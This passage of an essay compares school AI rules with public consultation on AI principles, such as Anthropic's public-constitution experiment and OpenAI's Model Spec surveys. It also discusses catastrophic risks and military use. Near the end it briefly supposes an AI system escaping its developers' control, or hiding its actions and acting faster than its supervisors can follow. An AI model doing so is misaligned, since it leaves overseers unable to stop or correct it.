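group-aware consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

A statement needed a score of about 0.72 to be included, which it would reach with 85% agreement in each group. Suppose instead that 95% of group A and 40% of group B agree with a statement, and that group A is twice as large. About 77% of all participants agree, but the score is only 0.38, so the statement fails.

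*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) nevertheless calls the process a kind of majority rule. The score protects a minority that votes together often enough to form its own group, but a smaller minority scattered across both groups can still lose every vote. The researchers couldn't balance the sample by race because the survey company's tools didn't allow it, and they excluded people who had never read or talked about generative AI, though it may affect them too.

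The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their principles, one using the public's and the other using Anthropic's. The models performed about equally well on language and mathematics tests, but the public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested. It also answered some questions that the other model refused. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists think it was real.

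The public's model reflected Americans' political opinions slightly less well than the other model, across every political group the researchers compared. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, in line with the public's principles on impartiality. People may want a chatbot to be more neutral than they are. If so, a company that trained a model to share the average person's opinions would not be giving the public what it asked for.

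These differences fit the public's principles, but they don't show how reliably the model followed any particular one. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had yet to study how reliably models trained in the same way follow individual principles. The experiment also left the model to choose between conflicting principles. School rules show how much that choice can matter, since two teachers who agree that students should do their own thinking may disagree about whether to allow AI outlines.

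Abiri (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*. About half of the concepts in the public's principles matched Anthropic's, which Abiri calls a 50% divergence, yet the 79-page constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 doesn't mention the experiment. The experiment may still have influenced the constitution, and a principle that appears on only one list doesn't necessarily conflict with the other list.

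Abiri is right, though, that publishing rules doesn't give the public any authority over them. Anthropic wrote *Claude's Constitution*, which calls itself "the final authority" on the company's vision for Claude. An article in Lawfare similarly argues that Anthropic's framing overstates the constitution's legitimacy and plays down where the power to shape AI lies.

Anthropic has continued to consult people, but in ways that give them less control. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* reports that nearly 81,000 Claude users described how they use AI and what they hope for and fear from it. Far more people took part than voted on the principles, but they were all Claude users, and the study didn't ask them to choose between rules.

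Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes talks with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, which Anthropic hopes "might inform" the constitution. A discussion of how a mentor can serve as an outside conscience led Anthropic to try giving Claude a tool that reminds it of its ethical commitments, and Claude misbehaved less often in several internal tests.

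In OpenAI's 2025 survey, participants each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranked the possible responses and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure probably overstates support for the Model Spec. Participants didn't review the document, and the model that applied it had already been trained on human preference data, so its judgments might have matched people's even where the Model Spec was vague. OpenAI also didn't ask participants whether its final proposals matched what they meant. OpenAI acknowledges that a process with many automated parts "may not offer enough legitimacy".

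CoVal preserves more of the disagreement. Its full version contains about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, and some of the criteria contradict each other. For a question about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to avoid moral or religious commentary and another was to include Islamic context. The criteria correctly predicted a person's preference between two new responses a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So even when people explain their values carefully, their preferences are hard to predict from a shared list.

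Teams funded by OpenAI grants made some progress on finding agreement. One team produced guidelines, including on vaccine information, that each had more than 72% support among Democrats, independents and Republicans. But every session also included a few people who strongly opposed limits on which questions AI could answer, and majority voting produced results they rejected. *OpenAI x DFT* reports another team's trial with 500 Americans on divisive topics, such as how a chatbot should respond to someone who asks for advice about abortion.

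The projects show that companies can collect public views and train models on them, so premise 3 is at least partly true. They show much less about sharing power. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents public feedback as a way to help keep humanity in control of AI, but OpenAI's staff decided which suggestions to accept. A school board can also ignore parents, but parents can vote against its members afterwards.

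### Objections to learning from schools

Schoolwork is unusual because it is meant to teach the person doing it. Someone who hires an accountant wants a correct tax return and doesn't care whether the accountant learned anything. Most bans on AI in student work therefore have no equivalent in an office. Training is an exception, since a junior doctor who lets AI read every scan may never learn to notice its mistakes.

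The rules for school staff are a better guide to work and medicine, because when staff grade or discipline students, their decisions affect someone else. Schools usually want a person to be responsible for such decisions. In Bigman and Gray's experiment on a risky operation, most participants chose a doctor who takes advice from a computer. The experiment is better evidence than any school rule that the principle of human responsibility applies to medicine.

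Another objection is that the students most affected by school AI rules can't vote for the school board members who make them. Parents can vote with their children's interests in mind, but that answer is more convincing for a seven-year-old than for a 17-year-old, who will soon work with AI and may know more about it than the board does. Boards could at least ask students to comment on draft rules.

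AI governance has the same problem on a larger scale. People in dozens of countries use Claude, but only American adults voted on the principles in the 2023 experiment. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small and not globally representative. Even a representative sample of the world's adults would leave out children, who will live with the results the longest.

School rules may also agree because of shared templates or ignorance. Ignorance matters more for some rules than for others. A mother can want a person to decide whether her son repeats a grade without knowing how a language model works. But she needs to know how often detectors are wrong before she can sensibly judge a rule that lets teachers punish students because of a detector score.

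Even informed and independent agreement wouldn't prove that a rule is right. Many communities once accepted teachers hitting children. The harm from a popular rule can also fall mostly on a minority, such as students wrongly accused of using AI. School rules are therefore mainly evidence of descriptive legitimacy, meaning what people accept. Abiri also uses legitimacy in this sense, and warns that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a public revolt. People could also come to accept an AI system that harms them.

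A government should still consider whether people accept its rules. If two rules on reporting AI use are about equally fair, the one that people accept will probably work better, because more people will report honestly. That reason no longer applies if one of the rules is clearly unjust.

Finally, the rules have changed too often to be a stable guide. A company that had copied New York's school rules since January 2023 would have had to reverse its policy twice. But teenagers' views on AI essays have been steadier, and few policies have ever let students hand in an AI essay as their own.

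OpenAI's grant teams, however, found that public views on AI changed often, sometimes from day to day. Regular reviews are a better response than giving up on public input. In one team's sessions, an average of 85% of participants supported a clause calling for regular updates to the policy they had chosen. Companies already rewrite their rules often enough to make regular reviews practical. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a revision in October 2026 that reorganized the document around five values. Asking the public again before such revisions would add some delay but wouldn't require a new kind of work.

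### Which questions do school rules leave out?

School AI rules cover who may use a finished product and for what, but not whether a company should build a more powerful model, how to test it, or when to stop. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists four risks from the most advanced AI: biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI that escapes its developers' control, and AI that speeds up these dangers by automating AI research.

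Teachers and parents have little experience that would help them judge catastrophic risks from AI. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes that developers test their most capable models for these risks, bring in outside evaluators, disclose the results and any incidents, and answer to the government. The closest equivalent in schools is software approval, which in New York is mainly a privacy check. Voters could still help decide how much risk is acceptable, but whether a particular test measures that risk is a question for specialists.

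The principle that a person must answer for serious decisions also needs more work before it can apply to these risks. School rules generally assume that whoever delegates a task can take it back. A school can require a teacher to approve each grade because the teacher has time to read the essay and can refuse. An AI system that hides what it is doing, or acts faster than its supervisors can follow, could leave someone formally responsible for actions they had no chance to stop.

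Military use raises a question that schools never face, which is who should decide whether AI may help choose bombing targets. Abiri recounts that in February 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded unrestricted access to Claude, and Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Those limits came from the company's contract, not its constitution, which covers its general-access models but not some models for specialized uses. Abiri argues that the decision should rest with legislatures, treaties and the public, and not depend on the courage of one chief executive.
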